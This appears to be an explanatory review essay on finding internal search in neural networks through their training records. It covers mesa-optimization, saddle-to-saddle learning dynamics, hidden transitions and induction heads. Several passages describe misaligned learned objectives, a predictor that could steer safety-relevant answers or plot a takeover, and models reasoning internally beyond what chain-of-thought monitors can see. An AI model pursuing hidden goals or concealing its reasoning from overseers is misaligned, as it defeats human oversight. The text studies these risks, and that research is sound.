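# Training-trajectory evidence for the emergence of internal search in neural networks

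## What is internal search, and why look for it during training?

Internal search is computation inside a neural network that generates several candidate plans or answers, evaluates them and selects one. In a conventional chess program, programmers write the search procedure, and anyone with the source code can read it. A neural network's computation forms without anyone writing it, as training adjusts the network until its outputs are good. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". To find out whether a network searches, researchers can analyze the finished network or go back through the saved record of its training and look for the period in which search appeared.

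### How training leaves a record

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that stay fixed once training ends. A large language model has billions of them. Given an input, such as a sentence or a picture of a maze, the network computes the formula layer by layer. This produces intermediate values, called activations, which change with the input.

Training usually starts from random parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small random batch of data, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the full list of parameters, L is the loss on the batch and η is a small step size. A training run repeats this step many times. The update uses only the slope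 of the loss and has no term for planning or goals, so if a network comes to search, it is because searching lowered the loss or developed alongside something that did.

During training, engineers save copies of the network's parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals. Together, the checkpoints trace the training trajectory, the path the parameters took. Each checkpoint is a working network, so a researcher can load one from early in the run, give it the same maze as the final network and compare the activations. The parameter values between two checkpoints are lost unless someone repeats that stretch of training.

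### One maze, several methods

A small maze has its entrance at the bottom. Two squares north of the entrance, the corridor splits. The west arm reaches a dead end after three squares, and the east arm runs for two squares before turning north into the exit. The correct moves are north, north, east, east, north.

A network could store these moves in a lookup table with one entry per square. It could apply a heuristic, a stored rule that usually works, such as "follow the right-hand wall". Or it could search, by extending a route along each arm, finding that the western one is a dead end and outputting the eastern one. All three methods produce the same five moves, so an observer couldn't tell from the moves which one the network used.

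If the exit is moved to the end of the west arm, the table still sends the network east into a dead end. The wall-follower also goes east, turns round and arrives late, while the searcher goes west at once. Solving new mazes is therefore some evidence of search, but it is weaker than it looks, because a network could solve any loop-free maze without comparing two routes, by blocking off dead-end squares until only one corridor remained.

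*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) treats search as a property of a system's internal structure, not of its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no algorithm.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if it passes two tests. Let z be its current activations, s a situation that may arise later, and m a simple model such as a logistic regression. First, m(z, s) must predict, accurately enough, the action that the network will take in s. Second, when researchers alter z so that m gives a different action, the network's later behaviour must change to match. Search requires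 more than causally representing a plan. It is a decision process that generates multiple partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes, even if only roughly, and selects the plan with the highest value.

The extra demand matters because a network could represent a plan that causally affects its moves without doing any search. The dead-end blocker, which does no search, might encode its whole route in its activations before the first move. A researcher who changed "east" to "west" at the junction in those activations might then send it west.

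Real networks may be less tidy than any of these. The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on instincts built through years of explicit calculation but calculates almost nothing in that second. It predicts a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts, growing gradually from one model generation to the next. The main reason it gives is that a network with a fixed number of layers can take only a fixed number of steps per pass, and repeating one clean procedure across layers uses those steps poorly. Some readers disagreed, pointing to experiments in which small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) seem to perform something close to gradient descent within a single pass. If the essay is right, whether a network searches will often have no yes-or-no answer, but one can still ask how many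 candidates it represents and whether it compares them.

### Search and goals are separate questions

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for outputs, plans or policies that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. SGD is an optimizer in this sense, and they call it the base optimizer and the loss its base objective. They worry about the case where SGD produces a network that is itself an optimizer, and they introduced the term mesa-optimization for it. The network is then a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective, which can differ from the base objective. For example, if a network is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, it might learn to search for routes to red things instead, and nobody would notice the difference until it was given a maze with doors of another color.

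Why would SGD build such a thing? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose a task comes in N versions, each needing a completely different policy, and SGD has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of policies still in play. Building a network that can do x bits of optimization for itself costs f(x). SGD has to spread what is left over all N versions, whereas the network can aim all of x at the version in front of it. The total reaching each version is

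(P − f(x))/N + x.

If each further bit uses more of the budget than the last, and the budget is large enough, this total is largest where f′(x) = N. A more varied task therefore justifies a search that uses more of the budget. As an invented example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 versions, the best x is 5, which raises the total from 1,000 to 1,002.5. With 100 versions, the best x is 50, which raises the total from 100 to 125.

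Search can also be the more compact solution. A general path-finding procedure takes less description than a list of every turn in one long maze, so pressure toward short solutions might produce a network that solves all mazes after training on one. The model behind this argument makes questionable simplifications, by its authors' own account. It also doesn't address whether SGD, which moves in small steps, could reach a searching network.

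A mesa-objective does not have to be about the outside world. For example, the sentence "I saw the man with the telescope" has two grammatical structures, and a parser can build both, score them and output the more probable one. This is search with an explicit objective, but no part of it depends on the effects of the output. Goal-directed machinery, by contrast, is internal computation that selects outputs for the outcomes they are expected to bring about. A parser would contain such machinery if it chose the reading predicted to make its user more likely to buy a telescope.

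An agent may also pursue goals without search. The post *malign generalization without internal search* describes an agent that learns to land a spacecraft using separate heuristics for different situations and a switch that chooses among them. Such an agent could competently pursue the wrong goal in new conditions without ever comparing plans. One can reply that this is still optimization, with the switch setting the objective. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a tool that looks for competing plans would find none in this agent. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to expect coherent objectives, though they note in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for them.

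### A predictor that should have no goals

The distinction matters for proposals to build capable AI that pursues no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such design, called Scientist AI, which is meant to predict what agents do without being an agent itself. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine, a neural network, answers questions with probabilities. People would use the system for research and to vet the actions of other AI systems.

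The authors recognize that this could go wrong because forecasts influence the people who read them. A predictor that maximized its long-run accuracy would benefit from making the world more predictable, and if either of two forecasts would come true once published, something has to determine which one the predictor gives. Their main defence is to train the system on a fixed objective that has no contact with the real world, and to keep it from carrying memory between questions. They also appeal to simplicity. Each extra bit in a theory halves its prior probability, so ten bits of hidden "agentic instructions" would cut it by a factor of 1,024. But that calculation applies to the theories, not to the inference machine, whose parameters are learned in training. For that network, they argue more loosely that computation used to plot a takeover would reduce its accuracy elsewhere.

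The Scientist AI proposal lets the inference machine use extra computation to refine a prediction through search, similar to the tree search in the Go program AlphaGo. Finding search in such a system would therefore not refute the claim that it has no goals, though finding goal-directed machinery would.

In a later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the safety claim quantitative. They prove under stated assumptions that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of loss, under the distribution from which training starts, and C is the factor by which training can raise that share. If R were one in a billion and C a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. They expect C to be small because their training never rewards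 a predictor for the consequences of its answers, which is a fairly good reason but does not measure C. They acknowledge a remaining concern that an optimizer in the network's weights could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They think such an optimizer would either show up in the explanations or need a coordinated pattern of errors that raises the loss. C describes what training does, so the training record is a natural place to look for evidence about it, although one run is a single draw from the distribution that the theorem covers.

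### Why not just read the model's reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text showed everything, there would be less need to look inside the models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how far overseers can rely on this text. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

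One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model tested had reached about 6 minutes. This ability will probably keep improving, since *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., OpenAI, 2026) found that base models which predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. These results don't prove that the models search internally, because a deep stack of heuristics might produce the same results, but they are consistent with a substantial amount of search that no transcript would show.

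### Developmental interpretability and its transitions

In 2023, researchers from AI alignment and singular learning theory (SLT) launched a programme called developmental interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network by tracing how it formed during training. SLT is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. The programme takes its name from developmental biology, which explains an organism by following its development from the embryo. Barez and colleagues now count the programme among six research orientations in the field.

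Its founders supposed that networks learn enough in sudden steps, which they called phase transitions, to organize the study of networks around them, though they did not think all learning is sudden. They expected transitions to be easy to spot and to recur across networks. At a minimum, they hoped to tell other researchers when and where to look. More ambitiously, they hoped to stop a training run when something like deceptiveness began to form. There is a good safety argument for focusing on transitions, because observers can extrapolate while a network changes slowly but not when it changes suddenly. Sympathetic critics replied that a broader view of learning might be more useful than one built around transitions.

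Researchers have used "phase transition" for at least three different events. A structural transition is a rapid change in the computation inside the network. In the maze example, the network might switch from wall-following to search over a short stretch of training. If both methods solve the training mazes equally well, the loss may barely change. A dynamical transition is a plateau in loss or behaviour followed by a rapid change under SGD, as when the share of solved mazes stays at 40% for a long time and then rises sharply. That rise could come from search or just from a better heuristic.

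Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every parameter setting given the data, and the resulting distribution is called the posterior. A Bayesian phase transition is a jump in the posterior from one region of parameter settings to another as the amount of data grows, and it involves no training steps. For example, the posterior might concentrate on lookup tables when the data contain 50 mazes, and on parameters that search when they contain 5,000. SLT has theorems about such jumps. The programme's founders conjectured that most sudden changes seen during training are also Bayesian phase transitions. They conceded that the link was unclear, because a single SGD run is rather like a single particle, and physicists do not speak of a phase transition in one particle.

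### Finding search and ruling it out

To detect search, a researcher needs one convincing case in which the activations contain competing candidates, the network compares them, and interventions change which one it selects. Ruling search out is much harder, because the method must be able to detect search in any form it might take.

Some architectures rule out internal search. Hubinger and colleagues note that a purely tabular model, which learns the output for each input separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer. Their other easy case, tic-tac-toe, is less conclusive. Simple rules are enough to play the game perfectly, so a network doesn't need to search, but a particular network might still do so. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* makes this point about much of the debate. It argues that people feel reassured after refuting the arguments for expecting mesa-optimizers, but that they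 need a strong argument that none will appear, which nobody yet knows how to give.

It is also hard to show experimentally that a network does not search. Taufeeque and colleagues found a causally represented plan in their Sokoban network but no mechanism for comparing plans. They still had only low confidence that the network does not search, because it might use a heuristic they had not thought to test. Inferring the absence of search from an uneventful training run likewise requires a positive control, a run in which search is known to form, to show that the measurements would have detected search.

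## Why do neural networks learn in stages?

One training run can contain several dynamical transitions, in which the loss plateaus and then drops rapidly. Barez and colleagues list two theories of why this happens. Singular learning theory (SLT) concerns the geometry of parameter space. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics follows the path of gradient descent, which can be calculated by hand in the simplest networks.

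A saddle point is a parameter setting where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. At the top of a mountain pass, for example, the ground is level but slopes down on two sides and up on the other two. Gradient descent slows near a saddle point because the gradient there is tiny, and it speeds up once it has moved far enough downhill. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training passes close to several saddle points in a row. The loss plateaus during each slow passage and drops with each escape.

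### A network with two parameters

The smallest network that behaves this way multiplies its input x by a number a, and then multiplies the result by a number b. Its output is abx. Suppose that the correct output is always sx, where s is a fixed positive number, and that x² averages 1 over the data. With the customary factor of one half, the squared-error loss is

L = ½(s − ab)².

If the steps are very small, gradient descent is close to a continuous motion known as gradient flow, in which each parameter changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

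da/dt = (s − ab)b and db/dt = (s − ab)a.

The rates for a and b each contain the other parameter as a factor, because changing a hardly affects the output while b is near zero, and vice versa. At a = b = 0, both gradients are zero and neither parameter moves. This point is a saddle, since the loss falls if a and b grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs.

The output depends only on the product w = ab. By the product rule,

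dw/dt = b(da/dt) + a(db/dt) = (s − w)(a² + b²).

If a and b start out equal, their rates are equal and they stay equal. Researchers call such layers balanced. In that case a² + b² = 2w, which gives

dw/dt = 2(s − w)w.

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows until it runs short of food. If w starts at w₀, the solution is

w(t) = s / (1 + (s/w₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

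While w is small, it grows at a rate of about 2sw. This is a constant percentage of w, as with compound interest, so growth is very slow at first. With s = 4 and w = 0.001, the rate is about 0.008. By the time w reaches 2, the rate is 8, a thousand times as high. After that, growth slows as the factor (s − w) approaches zero.

A network with only one parameter w would follow dw/dt = s − w instead, so it would learn fastest at the beginning and have no plateau. The plateau therefore comes from multiplying one layer by another.

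### Stronger patterns come first

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them. It can only compute linear functions, but its path through training is nonlinear, as the two-parameter example shows. The singular value decomposition splits the target matrix into modes. Each mode links one input pattern to one output pattern, with a strength s called its singular value.

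For two layers, the logistic equation holds separately for each mode when the input variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the data contain no noise, the layers are balanced, and the weights do not mix modes. Then w measures how much of a mode the network has learned, and it rises from near zero to s. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) takes these conditions from earlier work by Andrew Saxe and others.

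For example, a target could have three modes, of strengths 4, 2 and 1. In the solution, the network has learned half of a mode when w = s/2, which happens at time ln(s/w₀ − 1)/(2s).

| Strength of the mode | Half-way time from w₀ = 0.001 | Half-way time from w₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 0 |

When training starts from an initial value of 0.001, the loss barely changes at first, and then the network learns the modes in order of strength. When it starts from 0.5, the weakest mode is already half learned, the other two reach their half-way points almost together, and the loss falls immediately. The plateaus disappear even though the data and network are the same, so learning in stages depends on initialization.

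A smaller starting value separates the stages further. Starting from one millionth, the half-way times are about 1.90, 3.63 and 6.91. The loss begins near 10.5 and later has two more clear plateaus, near 2.5 and 0.5, whereas starting from 0.001 produced only bends there. A mode takes ln(81)/(2s) to go from 10% to 90% of its strength, whatever its starting value, so a smaller start lengthens the wait before the rise but not the rise itself.

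On each later plateau, the network is again close to a saddle. After the first rise, for example, it has learned the strongest mode and almost nothing of the other two. Its matrix is the best possible with a single mode, and the network leaves this saddle only as the second mode slowly grows. The function the network computes becomes more complex one mode at a time. Corlouer and colleagues saw the same order in a six-layer linear network with five modes, where SGD noise delayed the stages but did not reorder them.

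The choice of optimizer can affect staged learning more than the noise does. Muon is a newer optimizer that adjusts each update so that strong and weak directions move at similar speeds. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a simplified version of Muon removes the staged preference for simple solutions in linear networks and in a linear form of attention.

### Parts that are useful only together

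The two-parameter network is an example of what some alignment researchers call multi-component learning. Performance on many tasks depends on several parts of a network, and no part helps much without the others. For example, an attention head, the component of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, has four matrices. Two determine where the head reads from, and two determine what it passes on. If three are right and the fourth is random, the head is nearly useless.

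The gradient on each part is therefore weak at first. As one part improves, the gradient on the others grows, and their improvement strengthens the gradient on the first. This feedback produces an S-shaped curve, as it does in the equations above, where a and b are each a factor in the other's rate of change.

The original experiments on this account used small problems. In one, gradient descent had to fit a large matrix of rank one (one with a single mode) as the product of two learned vectors. Random vectors in 100 dimensions are almost perpendicular to the right ones, so most of what they contain is irrelevant. The loss first dipped as the irrelevant part shrank, then stayed level while the small correct part grew, and then dropped again. For a full-rank matrix, built from 100 pairs of vectors, the plateau disappeared, because that many random vectors already overlap with every part of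 the target. It seemed to return when Adam, another common optimizer, replaced gradient descent. An attention-head example also had a plateau, but it left out the head's nonlinearity and used an artificial loss, so it is more an illustration than a test.

Learning is delayed longer when more layers start small. Suppose that r layers all start at a small size ε and grow together. Each layer's gradient contains the other r − 1 layers as factors, so each layer grows at a rate proportional to their shared size raised to the power r − 1. With one small layer there is no real delay. With two, the delay grows like log(1/ε), and with three or more it grows like 1/ε^(r−2). Reducing the starting size from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the delay about 1.5 times as long for two small layers, 10 times as long for three and 100 times as long for four.

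Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove that this law also holds for deep networks with smooth nonlinearities. The law depends on the number of layers that start with small weights, while the total depth changes only the constant factor. The length of the plateau is also inversely proportional to the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and target, so the plateau lengthens if two features of the target contribute to that correlation in opposite directions and partly cancel. They tested the law on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 by fitting a constant to one training condition and predicting the escape times in the others. The predictions were close, including under SGD.

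This mechanism would apply to internal search if generating candidates were useless without evaluating them, and the reverse, which is a separate question.

### How far apart the steps are

In a linear network, the strength of a mode determines its place in the learning order. For nonlinear targets, *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) proposes a different measure, called leap complexity. Suppose the input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the target is a sum of products of a few of them. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible.

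The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has leap 1, because each product adds one new input. The single product x₁x₂x₃x₄ has leap 4. An intermediate case, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, also has leap 4, because its products add one, two and then four new inputs.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, ignoring logarithmic factors, SGD needs about d steps to learn a function of leap 1 and about d^(k−1) steps for a larger leap k. With 100 inputs, that is on the order of a hundred steps for the staircase of four products and a million for the single product of four inputs, even though both targets depend on the same four inputs. In the staircase, the term x₁ produces a strong gradient, and once the network uses x₁, the term x₁x₂ makes x₂ easier to find. The single product gives only a weak signal, on the order of d^(−3/2), until the network has aligned with all four inputs at once.

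In one experiment, a two-layer network with 300 neurons had to learn the sum of four products, which contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 of its 100 inputs respectively. It learned them in that order, from easiest to hardest, with a plateau before each of the larger ones, as if following a curriculum, though nobody had designed one.

The proven result is narrower than the conjecture. It covers two-layer networks with smooth nonlinearities, Gaussian inputs and a representative class of target functions, and assumes a modified SGD that trains the layers one after the other and restricts each step. The proof of staged learning also requires the leaps to increase in size as training goes on. It is still an open question whether the result holds when a small leap follows a large one.

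Leap complexity matters to the argument that training may lead to search because search is compact, since a compact function can still be hard for gradient descent to find. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) studies sparse parity, the task of computing the product of k inputs out of D. If the relevant inputs are already known, a network needs a number of neurons proportional to k, however large D is. But to discover those inputs in an idealized model of gradient learning, the number of samples multiplied by the diversity of the initial neurons must reach about D^(k−1). If the first pieces of a solution bring no improvement, its compactness is a poor guide to when it will appear.

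### From linear networks to modern architectures

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) give the broadest account so far in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They treat a layer as a collection of interchangeable units, which are neurons, attention heads or convolutional kernels (small filters that slide across an image), depending on the architecture. They call a function simple if a network with few units can compute it.

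Wide networks provably contain the resting points of narrow ones, where the gradient is zero. For example, suppose a one-neuron network has reached the best solution it can. If we add a second neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, then for common types of neuron the output stays the same and the gradient is still zero. But the loss may now fall in some direction that uses the new neuron, in which case the old optimum has become a saddle.

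The paper next shows that there are paths between these saddles. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so under gradient flow they stay identical and keep acting as a single neuron. The parameter settings with this property form an invariant manifold, a surface that gradient flow stays on if it starts there. A network on such a surface behaves like a narrower network, and it can move along the surface from one saddle to the next while its function stays simple.

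Both results apply to deep networks and to fully connected, convolutional and attention layers. They show that the saddles and the routes exist, but not whether training follows them. To address that question, Zhang and colleagues analyze two-layer networks in detail and find two mechanisms.

In linear networks, the data cause the separation. All units grow fastest in the direction of the strongest mode, as in the example with strengths 4, 2 and 1. In the second group, which includes a simplified attention layer without its usual nonlinearity, the separation comes from small differences between the units' starting weights. Each unit grows roughly according to dv/dt = v², so a small initial lead becomes a large one. If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is only at 0.083.

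The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding neurons to a linear network hardly changes its loss curve, while adding heads to linear attention shortens the plateaus, because the best-placed heads then start closer together. Giving all modes the same strength removes every plateau except the first in a linear network, but only shortens those in linear attention.

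The analysis of training is less complete than the results about saddles and routes. Zhang and colleagues analyze the first stage using equations that are accurate while the weights are small, then argue that later stages repeat the same process. Their account also excludes some ordinary networks, such as two-layer networks with tanh, a common smooth nonlinearity. The weights in these networks line up early in training much as they do in a linear network, but there is generally no invariant manifold that matches this arrangement, so the networks probably do not generally go from saddle to saddle.

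### What remains unproved for deep networks

For deep nonlinear networks, the firmest results concern the first escape. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies networks with the common ReLU design, in which neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. When all weights start tiny, the parameters first turn toward some direction while hardly growing, then grow rapidly along it. In the fastest of these escape directions, each weight matrix in the later layers is close to rank one, and the share of its squared size outside the main mode shrinks at least as fast as 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the layer number.

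The first few layers can be more complex, and the paper gives a small dataset for which the first weight matrix has rank two. The theorem describes the fastest escape direction, but training from a random start may follow a slower one. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that training then reaches a series of later saddles, and that the network's function has a slightly wider bottleneck at each one, but their analysis ends before the network has left the first saddle.

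Rawal and DeWeese's analysis also ends at the first escape, and their result complicates the picture of one feature per stage. Their network has a single output, and the target can contain several nonlinear features. All of these features begin to grow together, in proportions that the target and the data determine in advance. One drop in the loss can therefore reflect several features, so the number of drops is an unreliable measure of how many features a network has learned.

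The later saddles are harder to analyze. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) consider saddles at which some neurons have incoming and outgoing weights of zero. They prove that if training starts close enough to one of these saddles, it stays nearby for a long time while the small weights settle on a direction. In their experiments, gradient descent then moved to another saddle of the same kind, with more neurons in use. They could not prove that this always happens, and they describe saddle-to-saddle dynamics over a whole training run, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

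None of these theorems covers a full-size transformer trained on text with an optimizer such as Adam. Zhang and colleagues simulate deep networks that show plateaus, and they conjecture that each layer follows one of the two mechanisms they found in shallow networks. They leave open which layers of a transformer would take on new units at each stage. A transformer might also become more complex by bringing whole layers into use, because information can bypass a layer. A saddle is a plausible explanation when a large model's loss stays level and then drops, but nobody can yet infer one from the loss curve alone.

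### Lazy and rich training

Networks can also learn without going near a saddle. In the lazy regime, the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network acts like a linear model built on fixed features. Training hardly changes these features, which are the quantities the inner layers compute from the input, and mostly changes how the network combines them. In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the inner layers change substantially. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics belong to the rich regime and appear when the initial weights are very small.

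The two-parameter network can do both. Let a start at 10 and b at 0, so that the output again starts at zero. The sum a² + b² is now about 100 and stays there, and the equation for the product becomes

dw/dt ≈ 100(s − w).

This has no plateau. The half-way time is about 0.007 whether s is 4, 2 or 1, so the order of learning disappears too. To reach w = 4, b rises from 0 to about 0.4 while a goes only from 10 to 10.008, so the first layer, which computes the feature, barely changes.

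The theory of the lazy regime is much more complete than that of the rich regime, but Bantzis and colleagues point out that some functions can be learned only in the rich regime. A network that stayed lazy throughout training would also reveal little about development, because its features would barely change between checkpoints. Any search it performed would have to recombine features present at random initialization.

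Many runs fall between the two regimes. Zhang and colleagues found that with initial weights of intermediate size, the plateaus fade, but the network still learns solutions of roughly increasing complexity. A single run may also change regime. Corlouer and colleagues mention a hypothesis that this happens in grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and begins to generalize only much later. The network may start out lazy and then turn rich.

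A network whose loss falls smoothly and exponentially is not necessarily in the lazy regime. Zhang and colleagues constructed a counterexample by starting a linear network from large weights that already had about as many modes as the task required, though not yet the right ones. The loss fell rapidly and exponentially, with no plateau, while the network learned the same kind of low-rank solution that it reaches in the rich regime.

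## What changes inside a network can a smooth loss curve hide?

A smooth loss curve can also conceal sudden changes, because the loss is an average over many examples. Suppose a network has ten skills to learn, and each one matters for a tenth of the examples. On those examples, the loss follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that here stays near 1, drops, and then stays near 0:

ℓᵢ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^((t − τᵢ)/25)).

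Here t is the training step and τᵢ is the midpoint of the drop for skill i. Let the ten midpoints fall every 100 steps, from step 100 to step 1,000.

| Step | Loss on skill 5 | Loss on skill 6 | Mean loss over ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 450 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 550 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 600 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 650 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

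Each skill improves mostly within a 100-step window. The mean loss falls by 0.05 every 50 steps, and between steps 200 and 900 it stays within 0.003 of a straight line. Someone who saw only the mean loss could not tell this run from one in which all ten skills improved slowly together.

### The quantization model

Real loss curves flatten during training, roughly as a power law. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains this by supposing that knowledge comes in discrete units, or quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently used ones first. If the k-th quantum is needed with frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), the reducible loss remaining after n quanta are learned is proportional to n^−α. With α = 0.4, for example, a network must learn 32 times as many quanta to cut the remaining loss to a quarter.

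A smooth total loss can hide sudden drops in the loss on individual subtasks. One experiment used 500 artificial subtasks, some of which came up far more often than others. Each subtask was to compute the parity of three particular bits in a string of 100. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped at its own time, while the total fell smoothly. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) used 64 similar tasks and found that the transition in the total loss was 22.6 times as broad as in the median task.

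Michaud and colleagues compared language models of different sizes and found that the loss on some tokens (words or pieces of words) dropped at one size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggested that predicting most tokens draws on many quanta.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual tokens in more than 110 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens, and fitted a sigmoid to the loss on each token. The distribution of the sigmoids' midpoints, combined with one shared shape for the drop, closely reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell. This is good evidence that improvement on a token is concentrated in time, but weaker evidence for discrete quanta, because a sigmoid can be wide or narrow and the fit picks out only the main drop.

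*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model typically treats skills as independent, although some build on others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law but suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the effect of network size accurately but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. Even if these objections are right, a smooth loss can hide transitions as long as some parts of the network's performance change quickly and at different times.

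### The loss derivative and induction heads

The crudest way to find a transition is to look for a bump in the loss curve, where the loss briefly falls faster. This works only if the change affects many predictions. If a network acquired a search procedure that lowered the loss by 1 nat (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) on one token in a thousand, the average loss would fall by only 0.001 nats. Barez and colleagues warn that a flat derivative is not evidence that no transition happened.

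One transition in language models that is large enough to see in the loss curve involves induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely. In a standard transformer, this takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the second can find positions that follow a "Mrs".

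*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss at the 500th token from its loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this in-context learning score rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed level. During the same period, induction heads formed and the loss curve had a small bump.

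Even this improvement hid some predictions that got worse. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, for example, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The shared timing does not prove that induction heads caused the gain. The networks might have learned to combine their layers at that point, which would have made other mechanisms possible too. The large models also had only about 15 checkpoints to compare.

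They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In attention, every position has a key, a vector that determines which later positions attend to it. The new "smeared key" mixes the key at position j with the one before it:

k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁.

Each head has its own trained mixing weight σ(α), between 0 and 1. Since the key now carries information about the preceding token, one layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they had lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models also eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. Together, these results are strong evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning in small models, but Olsson and colleagues had no such removal experiments for their largest models.

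The window in which induction heads form varies between training runs. A later theoretical study, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), found that longer contexts delay their formation.

### Dividing a run into phases

The in-context learning score works because researchers had already chosen a capability to measure. Barez and colleagues describe a more general method by Hu and others (2023), which fits a hidden Markov model to several training metrics at once, such as the loss and the overall size of the weights. In this model, the run is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own typical metric values and probabilities of moving to the other states. Fitting the model gives a likely sequence of states, and each change of state marks a possible transition.

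This narrows down where to look. But a model with several states may split a slow drift into phases, and it cannot detect a change that affects none of the chosen metrics.

### POLCA: one example and one direction at a time

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, present a finer-grained method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). It separates the loss by example, then separates each example's loss by direction of movement through parameter space. The second step helps when one example depends on several skills, because the drops in loss from those skills would otherwise be hard to tell apart.

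The method begins by choosing directions. At regular intervals during training, it finds the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, considering only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. For each example x and direction b, it then estimates how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints comes from movement along b:

change along b ≈ (b · ∇L(x)) (b · Δθ) + a correction for curvature.

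Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on that example, and Δθ is the movement of the parameters. Suppose the parameters move 0.1 along one direction and 0.2 along another, and the loss on an example has slopes of −3 and −1 in those directions. Ignoring curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second lowers it by 0.2. Adding up these changes over training gives a separate loss curve for each example and direction. A clustering algorithm then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

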